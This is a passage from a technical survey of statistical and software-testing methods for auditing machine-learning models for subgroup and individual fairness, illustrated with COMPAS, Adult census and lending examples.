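These are worst-case results, but auditing can also be hard on well-behaved data. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) showed that auditing linear threshold subgroups remains hard when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extended the result to thresholds through the centre of the distribution. Every such subgroup contains half the population,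 so the difficulty doesn't come from small subgroups. Both results assume that Learning With Errors, a problem in cryptography about solving noisy equations, is hard.

Kearns and colleagues concluded from the same equivalence that an auditor can look for violations with ordinary learning methods, which often succeed on problems that are hard in the worst case. To audit false positive rates, their auditor takes everyone whose true label is negative, subtracts the overall false positive rate from each person's prediction, and fits a linear regression of the result on the protected attributes. The people with positive fitted values form one candidate subgroup, and a second regression with the signs reversed gives another. The auditor then keeps the candidate with the larger violation.

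They built this auditor into a training procedure and used it to predict which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The data included 18 protected attributes, most of which described racial composition. In each round, the auditor looked for the subgroup with the largest violation, and the learner adjusted its model to reduce that violation. The resulting models ranged from an error of about 12% with a violation of 0.025 to an error of about 21% with no violation that the regression could find, though it may have missed some. Always predicting low crime would give an error of about 30%.

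### Certifying some subgroups and flagging others

If the list of subgroups is short enough to go through, an auditor can assess each one instead of only looking for the worst. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish between certifying a subgroup, which means showing that its disparity is within a tolerance, and flagging it, which means showing that its disparity exceeds a tolerance. A subgroup with too little data may be neither certified nor flagged.

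For certification, they calculate bounds that hold for all subgroups at once. The disparity of a subgroup is its average on some measure, such as the false positive rate, minus a target, such as the average for everyone. The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit sample, with replacement, and recalculates every disparity. This is a bootstrap, which uses resampling to estimate how much a statistic varies by chance. The auditor records the largest change in any subgroup, after scaling for size, and repeats the process hundreds of times. If t is the 95th percentile of these largest changes, the margin around a subgroup's disparity in the version they recommend is

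t σ / √p,

where p is the subgroup's share of the sample and σ is the standard deviation of the measure. A subgroup a quarter as large gets a margin twice as wide. Below a minimum share, which they set at 1%, the margin grows much faster, and halving the size quadruples it.

Because t comes from the worst subgroup in each resample, all the bounds hold simultaneously with a probability of about 95% in large samples. The method also accounts for the correlation between estimates for overlapping subgroups, such as black women and black women under 25, which Bonferroni ignores. In one simulation, bounds with a nominal confidence of 90% all held in 84% of trials with 100 records and 88% of trials with 1,600.

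To flag subgroups, Cherian and Candès use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They audited the COMPAS risk scores of 6,781 defendants across intersections of race, sex and age, looking for subgroups with false positive rates more than 5 percentage points above average. They limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. The audit flagged young black defendants, but also nearly every other subgroup under 25, so ProPublica's comparison by race had captured only part of the pattern.

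They also examined predictive values, the measure that Northpointe had defended. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, they certified with 90% confidence that black defendants were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 for predictive values at least 5 percentage points below average. A higher-risk score was therefore weaker evidence that a woman would reoffend, which a comparison by race alone would not reveal.

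The bootstrap is slow, and its confidence intervals can contain the true value less often than their stated level. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) replaces resampling with a calculation on the original records. To test a proposed set of disparities, the auditor starts with a weight of 1/n on each of the n records and finds the smallest change in weights that would give the weighted sample exactly those disparities. If the proposed values are true, a measure of that change follows a chi-squared distribution, which the auditor can use to calculate a p-value. A variant measures the change by squared distance, which gives a direct formula.

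| Simulation with 10 subgroups | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood | Squared-distance variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% regions, 2,000 records | 93.3% | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Coverage of 95% regions, 8,000 records | 92.8% | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| Running time, 4,000 records | 50.4 minutes | 28.3 minutes | 2.3 seconds |

The variant is therefore far faster, but needs larger samples to be accurate. The comparison involved at most 10 non-overlapping subgroups, a much easier case than overlapping intersections. The certificate is also weaker than Cherian and Candès's. Tang and colleagues issue one whenever the test fails to reject zero disparity, which can happen just because the sample is small. The tolerance-based tests they published later in 2026 can also be used with Benjamini–Hochberg when the subgroups do not overlap.

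### What the search misses

All these methods need columns that describe the subgroup. If a lender's file doesn't record disability, a search can't identify disabled women as a subgroup, though the model may disadvantage them through a proxy such as gaps in employment. The auditor can sometimes add information from a census, but a neighbourhood average is weak evidence about a particular applicant.

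A small subgroup may provide too little evidence of a disadvantage even if the model refuses every member. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how high a subgroup's refusal rate must be, given its size, before a test can detect a disadvantage. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the probability that it refuses all five members of a subgroup by chance is about 3%, which is significant in a single test. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 subgroups, the auditor needs 12 refusals out of 12 for a significant result. If the model refuses 80% of all applicants, the auditor needs 38 out of 38 with the same correction.

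Small subgroups also produce large gaps by chance. If 14 subgroups of 40 people each have a true approval rate of 50%, the highest and lowest observed rates will typically be about 27 points apart. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, found its largest gaps at intersections such as race and insurance, where the smallest subgroups had 30 to 45 patients. The researchers had not planned significance tests for these intersections, so they declined to call the gaps findings. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows that training a model to close every observed gap may fit it to chance differences. The paper's alternative measure counts only the part of a gap that exceeds what sampling could explain.

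Even with an unlimited sample, a subgroup search can miss unfairness to individuals. Suppose a model approves a random half of the applicants in every subgroup. The approval rates match however finely the auditor divides the population, but two applicants with identical records can still get opposite decisions.

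## Comparing similar people: tests of individual fairness

If two applicants have identical records but get opposite decisions, comparing groups, however small, cannot settle the refused applicant's complaint. To address such complaints, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar for the task at hand. Researchers call this criterion individual fairness.

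Dwork and colleagues began with ways of satisfying demographic parity that are clearly unfair to individuals. A firm that has to interview equal shares of two groups can invite the weakest candidates from one group, then cite their poor performance as a reason to stop hiring from it. A firm can also cause harm through ignorance. For example, if the most talented minority students study engineering and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true in the majority, a firm that recruits finance students at equal rates from both groups will pick the less talented members of the minority because it ignores group membership.

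The criterion needs a fair metric, a distance function d that says how similar two people are for the task. A distance of zero means that none of the differences between them matter. If M(x) is the probability of each outcome for person x, the condition is

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ L · d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

For a yes-or-no decision, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of approval. With L = 1, two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have chances that differ by at most 10 percentage points. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Dwork and colleagues left L out of the original version because they built the scale into the metric, but later papers include it.

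The condition limits differences in applicants' chances of approval, so a lender that draws lots and gives everyone a 50% chance satisfies it, even though identical applicants can get opposite decisions. A model with a sharp threshold can violate it. If the model approves everyone who earns at least $40,000, applicants who earn $39,999 and $40,001 are very similar but get opposite decisions. Auditors therefore often test the model's score instead of its decisions. A score that rises steadily from 0 at $30,000 to 1 at $50,000 differs by only 0.0001 between these two applicants, but testing it leaves the threshold untested. Another remedy is to allow some slack, as *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) does by adding a small constant τ to the permitted difference.

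Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose the metric or a civil rights organisation to propose one, and they wanted it to be public and open to revision. Their example was an advertising network that sorted website visitors into 66 categories, which Capital One used to choose a credit card to show each visitor. Under their proposal, the network would assign visitors to categories in a way that met the fairness condition, and Capital One could only say how much each assignment was worth to it. The firm would be free to pursue profit among the classifiers that met the condition.

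### The lender under two metrics

Suppose only income counts, so two of the invented lender's applicants are at distance 0 if their incomes match and 1 if they don't. A high-income northerner and a high-income southerner are then at distance 0, but one is certain to be approved and the other is certain to be refused. The condition becomes 1 ≤ L · 0, which fails for every L. The lender's 200 applicants form 5,000 such pairs.

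Now suppose that postcode is a legitimate consideration, and that two applicants with different postcodes are at distance 1. The condition becomes 1 ≤ L, so the lender passes with L = 1 and fails with L = 0.5, even though its decisions are the same in both cases.

The metric also limits how far group approval rates can differ. Dwork and colleagues measured the gap between two groups by the earthmover distance, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for their distribution to match the other's. If L = 1 and no distance exceeds 1, this equals the largest gap in approval rates that a model can have while satisfying the condition. When only income counts, the lender's two groups have the same distribution, so any model that satisfies the condition must approve them at equal rates. When postcode counts, 20 of the 100 applicants in group A would have to move south,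 so the earthmover distance is 0.2 and the condition permits a gap of 20 percentage points, which is the lender's actual gap.

A metric that counts a proxy as relevant also permits the disparity that comes with it. Dwork and colleagues warned that if most members of a minority have low credit scores, and the metric puts low scorers far from everyone else, a hostile lender can show all low scorers an advertisement designed to drive them away, losing most of its minority customers and few of the others. For such cases, they suggested requiring demographic parity between the groups and relaxing the requirement to treat similar people similarly across groups, while keeping it within each group.

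### Comparing neighbours

The simplest audit compares each person with the most similar people in the sample. The auditor finds the k nearest neighbours of person i and computes a consistency score,

1 − (1/k) Σⱼ |f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)|,

where f is the model's output and the sum runs over the neighbours. A score of 1 means that all of them got the same result.

If the auditor measures distance on all the model's inputs, the lender gets a perfect score because each applicant has 49 others with the same income and postcode, and all ten nearest neighbours got the same decision. If the auditor drops postcode from the distance, about half of the equally near neighbours got the opposite decision, so the average score falls to about 0.5. An auditor who uses whatever columns are in the file unintentionally chooses a fair metric, which in this case is very lenient.

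The score can also change when the model's predictions stay the same. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shifted people's recorded features slightly while keeping every prediction fixed, which changed who counted as a neighbour. If no record moves by more than ε, a person's neighbours are guaranteed to stay the same only if the nearest non-neighbour is more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour. Audits of COMPAS data were much less stable than audits of census or bank marketing data, because more of the defendants had near-ties among their neighbours. Taking the median over the neighbours gave steadier results than taking the worst case, but a median can miss opposite treatment of four neighbours out of ten, which may be what the auditor is looking for.

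### Moving the data

A neighbour audit can only compare people who happen to be in the sample. Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, let the auditor construct similar people instead. The auditor chooses a loss ℓ, such as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and asks how much the average loss can rise if the data move a short way in the fair metric:

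FaiTH = max E_P[ℓ] − E_Pₙ[ℓ], over all distributions P with W(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε.

Here Pₙ is the audit sample and P is a rearranged version of it. W measures the least movement needed to turn one into the other, where moving a person counts as the square of the fair distance and nobody's true outcome may change. The budget ε keeps the moves short. Si and colleagues' projection test also moves applicants, but it finds the smallest change that makes the model look fair, while the FaiTH statistic (for Fair Transport Hypothesis) finds the most damaging rearrangement within a small budget.

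Suppose that income determines repayment. The lender then misjudges 100 of its 200 applicants, approving the low-income northerners and refusing the high-income southerners. If the similarity measure counts only income, applicants who differ only in postcode are at distance 0. The auditor can therefore move the other 100 applicants across the boundary, where the lender misjudges them too. The average loss rises from 50% to 100%, so FaiTH is 0.5. If a change of postcode instead counts as a distance of 1, and the average distance moved across the sample can be at most 0.1, the auditor can move only a tenth of the applicants, and FaiTH is 0.1.

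The auditor rejects the model if the lower confidence bound for FaiTH exceeds a tolerance. An ordinary bootstrap can give the wrong bound because the maximum does not always vary smoothly with the data, so Xue and colleagues used alternatives, one of which draws resamples much smaller than the original sample. The method needs only query access and reduces to a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. But the theory covers only finite feature spaces, in which the auditor can list every possible kind of person.

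The COMPAS data fit that restriction because they have a few age bands and categories of prior offences. Xue and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the data and audited it on the rest, repeating this 50 times. They set the distance between two people to zero if they differed only in race or sex and to infinity otherwise, so the audit is similar to the attribute flip. With this distance, FaiTH is the share of people whom the model classified correctly but would have misclassified with a different race or sex. It averaged 0.06, with a lower bound of 0.05. The model failed because the tolerance was 0.0365, the midpoint of published estimates of the share of American prisoners who are innocent.

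The solution also shows which people account for the result. Of the reoffenders over 45 whom the model classified correctly, 31 black men and 19 white men would have been classified as non-reoffenders had they been women. A developer can see where to look from this pairing, but not from a FaiTH value alone.

### Following the gradient

Nobody can list every possible applicant if incomes are exact. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness*, handled continuous features by starting from each real case and searching nearby. Let x₀ be a person's features and y₀ their true outcome. The search follows

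dX/dt = ∇ₓ[ℓ(f(X), y₀) − λ d²(X, x₀)], starting from X(0) = x₀.

The gradient ∇ₓ points in the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest. The first term moves the case towards features on which the model does worse, and the second penalises large moves in the fair metric. The second term does not penalise changes that the metric ignores, such as a change of postcode when only income counts. The search stops at a fixed time, after many small steps, and its endpoint Φ(x₀, y₀) is a similar person on whom the model does worse.

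The auditor then computes the ratio of the two losses for each of n cases,

rᵢ = ℓ(f(Φ(xᵢ, yᵢ)), yᵢ) / ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and takes the mean S and standard deviation V of these ratios. The lower 95% confidence bound is

S − 1.645 V/√n,

and the auditor rejects fairness if this exceeds 1.25. With a mean ratio of 1.40, a standard deviation of 0.9 and 400 cases, the bound is 1.33, so the model fails. With 50 cases, the bound is 1.19 and the same evidence of unfairness is not enough. If 1.40 is the true mean, the test has a power of about 95% with 400 cases and about 32% with 50.

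Maity and colleagues chose 1.25 because it is the reciprocal of four-fifths, but their test only loosely resembles the employment rule. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true outcome. On that scale, a ratio of 1.25 can mean a fall in probability from 50% to 42%, from 80% to 76%, or from 99% to 98.75%. The last change would rarely matter, but it counts as much as the first. The test can also miss severe treatment of a few people because it uses the mean ratio. If the ratio is 1 for 95% of cases and 5 for the rest, the mean is 1.20 and the model passes. A second version of the test compares error rates before and after the search, which avoids the problem with tiny losses.

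Maity and colleagues tried the test on four models that predict income from the Adult census data. The baseline was an ordinary neural network that did not receive race or sex. Project was the same network, trained after removing the directions in the data that best predict race and sex. Reductions is a method for satisfying group criteria, here equalized odds. SenSR trains a model for individual fairness by making it perform well on similar versions of its training cases, chosen to be the ones it handles worst. The table gives averages over 10 random splits of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on high earners and on everyone else, and the sex gap is the average of the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

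| Model | Balanced accuracy | Sex gap | Lower bound on loss ratio | Splits in which the test rejected fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 81.7% | 15.1 points | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Project | 82.5% | 14.7 points | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Reductions | 80.0% | 0.1 points | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 7.4 points | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

Leaving out race and sex did not make the baseline individually fair, as one would expect if other inputs act as proxies. Reductions almost eliminated the sex gap but had the worst loss ratio, perhaps because it balances the groups by treating similar members differently. The loss ratios for both methods varied a lot between splits, with standard deviations above 2, so the difference between the baseline's 3.68 and Reductions' 5.71 is weak evidence on its own. The difference is clearer in the error-rate version, at 2.26 and 3.28, with standard deviations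 of about 0.35. On COMPAS data, however, Reductions did slightly better than the baseline, at 1.76 against 2.39, though it still failed every time.

SenSR's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because Maity and colleagues trained it with a metric learned from the training data and audited it with a metric learned in the same way from the test data. The audit showed that SenSR met the standard it was trained to meet, but did not test whether that standard was right.

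Maity and colleagues used a simulation to show what happens when the metric is slightly wrong. They generated 400 people with two features, of which only the second was relevant, and tested logistic regressions with many combinations of weights. With the correct metric, the test rejected models that put a weight of more than about 1.5 on the irrelevant feature, whatever weight they put on the relevant one. When the researchers rotated the metric's discounted direction by 5 and 10 degrees, the test began to reject more of the models with large weights on the relevant feature, though it still identified models that gave no weight to the irrelevant feature as fair. The rotated metric treated a little of the relevant difference as irrelevant, so the test could reject a model for responding strongly to that difference.

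Maity and colleagues proved that a small error in the metric can change the loss ratio only by a limited amount, but that limit grows exponentially with the length of the search. A longer search is better at finding unfair treatment, but it weakens the guarantee against a mistaken metric.

### Learning a metric from data

No regulator has published a fair metric for lending or sentencing of the kind Dwork and colleagues hoped for, so researchers usually estimate one. Maity and colleagues used the quickest method. They fitted one logistic regression to predict sex and another to predict race from the remaining features, then made the metric ignore differences along the directions those regressions used.

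For the lender, this method gives the income-only metric. Income carries no information about group, so a regression that predicts group puts all its weight on postcode, and the metric leaves postcode out entirely. This would happen even if postcode were a very weak proxy for group, and even if everyone in the north repaid and nobody in the south did, because the method doesn't use repayment data.

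Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from examples of comparable people instead. Their first method, FACE, assumes that a person's features are a sum of the form

A u + B v + noise,

where u stands for the attributes that should not matter and v for those that should. People in a comparable group have nearly the same v, so most of the variation among them comes from u. FACE finds the main directions of that variation and removes them from the metric. Collecting more examples reduces the random error at the usual rate of 1/√n, but it does not remove the bias that arises if the supposedly comparable people differ in relevant ways.

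The second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that someone has labelled as comparable or not. It assumes that the probability of a "comparable" label is

2 / (1 + eˢ),

where s is the squared distance between the two people. The probability is 100% when s = 0, 54% when s = 1 and 9% when s = 3. The method then finds the metric under which the actual labels are most likely. Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when people can agree on clean groups, and EXPLORE when the judgments are noisy.

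Both methods were tested on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. With 1,200 popular baby names treated as comparable, each method removed five of seven unwanted associations, such as the link between African-American names and unpleasant words. Neither removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female ones.

On the Adult dataset, SenSR with an EXPLORE metric gave 96.6% of people the same prediction after a change of marital status, compared with 93.4% for SenSR's usual metric and 84.8% for an ordinary model. But Mukherjee and colleagues used income class, not human judgement, to decide which pairs were comparable. They labelled a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same class, and any two people in different classes as not comparable. If an employer had underpaid a woman, this rule would label her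 as not comparable to equally qualified men in a higher class, and the metric would build past discrimination into the audit.

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, asks a person for the judgments, and tries to keep the questions easy. The arbiter mostly answers questions such as "Is this applicant more like the second or the third?", which people find easier than giving a number. Those answers are enough to rank everyone by distance from one representative person, r. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people along the ranking. For N people, this takes on the order of N log N comparisons, but the number of numerical answers grows only with log N at a given precision. The estimated distance between any two people is

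|d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

If x is 0.2 from the representative and y is 0.7 from it, the estimated distance between x and y is 0.5. By the triangle inequality, the true distance is at least that. Taking the largest estimate from several representatives gets closer to the true distance.

Underestimating distances is safe for a developer, because a model that satisfies the condition with shorter distances also satisfies it with the true ones. But it can lead an auditor to judge a fair model unfair. If two very different applicants are equally far from the representative, their estimated distance is zero, and a model that rightly distinguishes between them will seem unfair. In the main results, Ilvento also assumes that there is a single arbiter, or several who always agree, and that their answers are consistent and never change.

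Human raters can be inconsistent. In *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked 20 Americans who said they had served on a jury to assess the same 200 defendants. On average, participants would have granted bail to 19% of the defendants they thought extremely likely to reoffend. One would have granted it to 77%, and at least one to none. Metrics learned from their risk ratings predicted ratings of other defendants only slightly better than Euclidean distance did, but were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was closer to a third. Wang and colleagues treated defendants with similar risk ratings as similar, so if a rater overestimates the risk for young black men, a metric that reproduces the ratings will also reproduce that error.

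### Comparing gradients with fAux

Castiglione, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *fAux*, tried to do without a metric. The auditor trains an auxiliary model g that predicts the protected attribute from the same inputs as the audited model f, then compares their gradients for each person. If a small change in the inputs that makes someone look more like a member of group A also raises their score, the model may be using group membership indirectly. With one protected attribute, the basic statistic is the size of

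(∇f · ∇g) / ‖∇g‖²,

which estimates how much the score changes for each unit of change in the predicted attribute. It becomes unstable where g is nearly flat, because the auditor is then dividing by almost nothing. A normalised version divides by ‖∇f‖ ‖∇g‖ instead, which gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 0 if the two models respond to unrelated features and 1 if they respond to exactly the same ones. Since it measures only direction, a score that barely changes can still get a 1.

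Castiglione and colleagues built eight synthetic datasets in which they knew which predictions were unfair. They measured average precision, which is 1 if a test ranks every unfair prediction above every fair one. The normalised version of their test, fAux, scored between 0.82 and 1.00, compared with 0.40 to 0.82 for the gradient search of Maity and colleagues and 0.43 to 0.88 for FlipTest. The comparison favoured fAux because the datasets contained the kind of bias it is designed to detect, and because the gradient search had to use a metric from a linear model while fAux used a neural network. fAux did little better than guessing when the link between the protected attribute and the outcome was weak, and it also did worse when the auxiliary model predicted the attribute poorly.

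I don't think fAux avoids choosing a metric, because it treats any feature that predicts the protected attribute as suspect, much as the regression method does. Suppose the lender used a smooth score based on postcode alone. The auxiliary model would also respond only to postcode, the cosine would be 1, and fAux would flag every applicant, whether or not northerners repaid more often. Someone still has to decide whether postcode is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan.

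### Access and missed violations

Both fAux and the gradient search need the model's gradients, so Maity and colleagues recommend their test mainly for a firm's own investigators. An outside auditor who can see the model's scores could estimate the gradients by changing one input at a time. For a model with 40 inputs, a 500-step search, as used on Adult, would take about 20,000 queries for each person in the audit sample. This method would fail if the system returned only decisions, because a small change in one input usually doesn't change the decision.

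A more basic problem is that the tests control false alarms but not misses. The gradient test's 5% limit on false alarms holds however early the search stops, because a short search can only find less unfairness. But stopping early can also make the test miss an unfair model. On Adult, the test rejected the unfair models only after the search had run for long enough, and Maity and colleagues advise auditors to run it for as long as they can. If the search stops when the mean loss ratio has reached 1.2, a larger sample will not help, since the auditor will only learn more precisely that the ratio is below 1.25. Tang and colleagues' screening tests miss less, but they are for disparities between groups.

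The Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people, including pairs that no auditor has examined. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* points out that no method based on sampling can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

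## Changing only the protected attribute: searching for flips and proving there are none

Tests of individual fairness require someone to decide which applicants are similar. Software engineers avoid that decision by using the attribute flip, which compares an applicant with a copy whose recorded sex or race is different. They treat a discriminatory pair like any other bug, and they can find one without a fair metric, a causal model or a record of who repaid their loans.

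*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) sets out this approach. Software testers usually need an oracle, a way to know the correct output for each input, and for most loan applications nobody has one. Flipping the attribute avoids the problem because the tester only checks whether two outputs match. It is also a controlled experiment, because the protected attribute is the only difference between the inputs that could explain a change in output.

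Like a subgroup search, flipping the protected attribute can expose differences in treatment that equal approval rates hide. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, a bank lends to a random 30% of one group and to the 30% of the other group with the most savings. Because the first group is selected at random, two runs can differ by chance. The auditor therefore has to repeat each query and compare the chances of approval, but most tools assume that the model is deterministic.

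Many software papers use the term "individual fairness" for the absence of discriminatory pairs. This condition is much weaker than the one Dwork and colleagues proposed, because it places no limit on how differently a model treats two people whose incomes differ by a dollar. A flip shows only that the model used the attribute. Galhotra and colleagues point out that using it isn't always wrong and leave the judgment to the people responsible for the software.

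### What a clean random search rules out

Galhotra and colleagues' tool, Themis, needs query access and a list of the inputs with their permitted values. *Fairway* (2020) describes how Themis picks random values for all the attributes and checks whether changing the protected one changes the output. The flip rate is the share of inputs for which it does. Galhotra and colleagues tried Themis on 20 systems, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some techniques for removing discrimination failed badly, with flips for as much as 98% of inputs in one part of the domain.

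Themis needs fewer tests because adding an attribute to a combination can never lower its flip rate. If changing race alone alters the decision for 13% of inputs, then at least 13% must flip when the tester can change race, sex or both. A tester looking for every combination with a flip rate above 10% can therefore skip testing the other combinations that include race. Shortcuts like this made the test suites 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

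Suppose the auditor draws n random pairs and finds no flips. If the true flip rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true flip rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no flips in 3,000 randomly sampled inputs would be just under 5%. So an auditor who finds none can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.1%. In general, when n sampled inputs produce no flips, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n.

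A rate below 0.1% can still leave many flips. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) reports that the Adult census data allow about 4.8 billion inputs, so a 0.1% rate would mean 4.8 million flips. If one input in a million flips, 3,000 random pairs have only a 0.3% chance of including a flip. Ruling out a rate that low would take about three million pairs without a flip. The bound also applies only to the kind of inputs the auditor sampled. A model that flips for one possible input in a million could still flip for one real customer in a hundred if real customers are concentrated where the flips are.

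Rare flips occur in practice. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, examined eight networks that predict whether a bank's customer will sign up for a product. In each of 100 rounds, they took 100 random records and changed each person's age at random. They found no flips in four of the networks, but a targeted search then found a discriminatory pair in all four.

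### Searching where flips are likely

The AEQUITAS generator of 2018, which is not the fairness toolkit of the same name, also starts with random sampling. It then makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of each discriminatory input it finds and tests the results. This works well if flips cluster. Suppose a lender requires a score of 0.6 from men and 0.7 from women. Applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 flip, and a small change in income will often leave them in that range.

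SG, a generator from IBM researchers in India, reaches more varied cases with symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and finds the conditions that lead to each path through the program. SG first fits a decision tree that imitates the model. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "income above $40,000 and no previous default". SG reverses a condition, uses a constraint solver to find an input that fits the new list, and tries that input on the real model. If the tree imitates the model poorly, SG wastes queries, but any flip it finds is genuine because the real model produced it. Both AEQUITAS and SG need only query access.

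ADF (2020) needs a neural network's gradients. It takes two inputs that differ only in the protected attribute and moves both in the direction that drives their scores apart. Once the two receive different predictions, it searches nearby for more such pairs by changing the attributes with the smallest gradients, since those changes are least likely to alter either prediction. A later version, EIDIG, calculates fewer gradients, and NeuronFair uses the activity of individual neurons to guide the search.

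All these generators need starting points for their search. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) trained a second model on data with the protected attribute swapped, for example with every man recorded as a woman and vice versa. They then started the search from people for whom the original and second models disagreed, instead of using random or clustered starting points. This raised the average number of discriminatory inputs found by AEQUITAS, SG, ADF and EIDIG from 1,803 to 3,038.

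Du and Chen's method, CausalFT, instead changes which attributes a generator varies. It estimates a causal graph from the training data and picks the unprotected attribute that the protected one affects most strongly. For age in the Adult data this is marital status, and for race in a law school dataset it is the admission test score. During the search, the two inputs in a pair may differ in both attributes, and the generator varies only the remaining ones. At the end, CausalFT counts an input as discriminatory only if changing the protected attribute alone changes the prediction. A mistake in the causal graph can therefore make the search less efficient, but it cannot make CausalFT count a fair pair as discriminatory.

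Du and Chen tested six generators on eight datasets and four kinds of model, with 10,000 generated inputs per run. The table shows how many of those inputs were discriminatory by sex for a five-layer network trained on Adult. ExpGA and BREAM are two more generators that need only query access.

| Generator | Access | Alone | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG | Queries | 2,260 | 2,480 |
| BREAM | Queries | 2,500 | 2,660 |
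| ExpGA | Queries | 2,670 | 2,490 |
| ADF | Inside the network | 2,720 | 2,840 |
| EIDIG | Inside the network | 3,080 | 3,010 |
| NeuronFair | Inside the network | 3,250 | 3,610 |

CausalFT made two of the generators slightly worse here, but it improved results in 93% of the 1,296 comparisons in the whole study, which also covered gaps between groups. It beat a version that chose the second attribute by correlation in 64% of comparisons, and most of the rest showed no clear difference. ExpGA, which only queries the network, found almost as many discriminatory inputs as ADF, which uses the network's internals.

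These counts measure how well a generator finds flips, not how often flips occur, because the generator is designed to test mostly where flips are common. A developer who reads "3,250 out of 10,000" as the share of customers affected will overestimate the problem, perhaps by a factor of ten.

Concolic testing (from "concrete" and "symbolic") applies a constraint solver to the network itself. The networks that Huang and colleagues studied use ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The tool runs one real record through the network, notes which case applied at each neuron, and uses the solver to find a value of the protected attribute that would switch some neuron to the other case. In a small example with two inputs, of which the first is protected, the record (0, 5) gets a decision of 0. The solver finds that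 the first input could be changed to 6, and the decision becomes 1. Starting from 1,500 records for each network, this search found a discriminatory pair in 23 of 25 networks. It needs the network's weights and can be slow, taking ten hours on one bank marketing network.

### Proving that no pair exists

Covering every possible input takes a proof instead of a search. Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, express the question as a set of constraints on two copies of the same network. One copy receives input x and produces a total y, and the other receives x′ and produces y′. A positive total means approval. The solver looks for values such that

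- every input lies within its permitted range,
- xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every unprotected input j,
- xₖ ≠ x′ₖ for the protected input k,
- one of y and y′ is positive and the other is negative.

If the solver finds such values, they are a discriminatory pair. If it proves that none exist, the network has no discriminatory pair in the domain. If it runs out of time, the answer is "unknown".

The difficulty is the number of branches. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of branches, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100. Fairify reduces the number by dividing the domain into small regions. Suppose a neuron computes income minus 60, in thousands of dollars. In a region where incomes run from 20 to 40, the total is always between −40 and −20, so the ReLU always outputs zero. Fairify can delete the neuron for that region without changing any decisions. If this kind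 of interval arithmetic can't determine a neuron's behaviour, a separate solver query may. The network fails if any region contains even one discriminatory pair, so certifying it requires a proof for every region.

If this isn't enough, Fairify can also delete neurons that were almost never active in a simulation. That may change some decisions, so the proof then covers the pruned network, not the original. Biswas and Rajan suggest that the developer could deploy the pruned network. Fairify can also allow small differences in other inputs, such as a five-year difference in age, or restrict the proof to people of interest, such as sales workers who work long hours.

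Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or responses to bank marketing. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) points out that Fairify found discriminatory pairs in 19 of them, reached no verdict on six and proved none fair. The lack of proofs mostly reflects the networks rather than a weakness in verification. Huang and colleagues found pairs in five networks for which Fairify had produced none within 30 minutes, and Fairify found one in a network where their search had found none. Together, the two methods found pairs in 24 of the 25 networks, so at most one could have been proved fair.

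A better test of a verifier is a network that has no discriminatory pairs. Huang and colleagues built five by setting every weight from the protected attribute to zero. Their verifier, PyFair, also joins two copies of the network and explores the branches by concolic testing. With a 30-minute limit, it proved two of the five fair, one in 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the limit. Anyone could see from the zero weights that all five were fair, so PyFair may well fail to prove a network fair when its fairness is less obvious.

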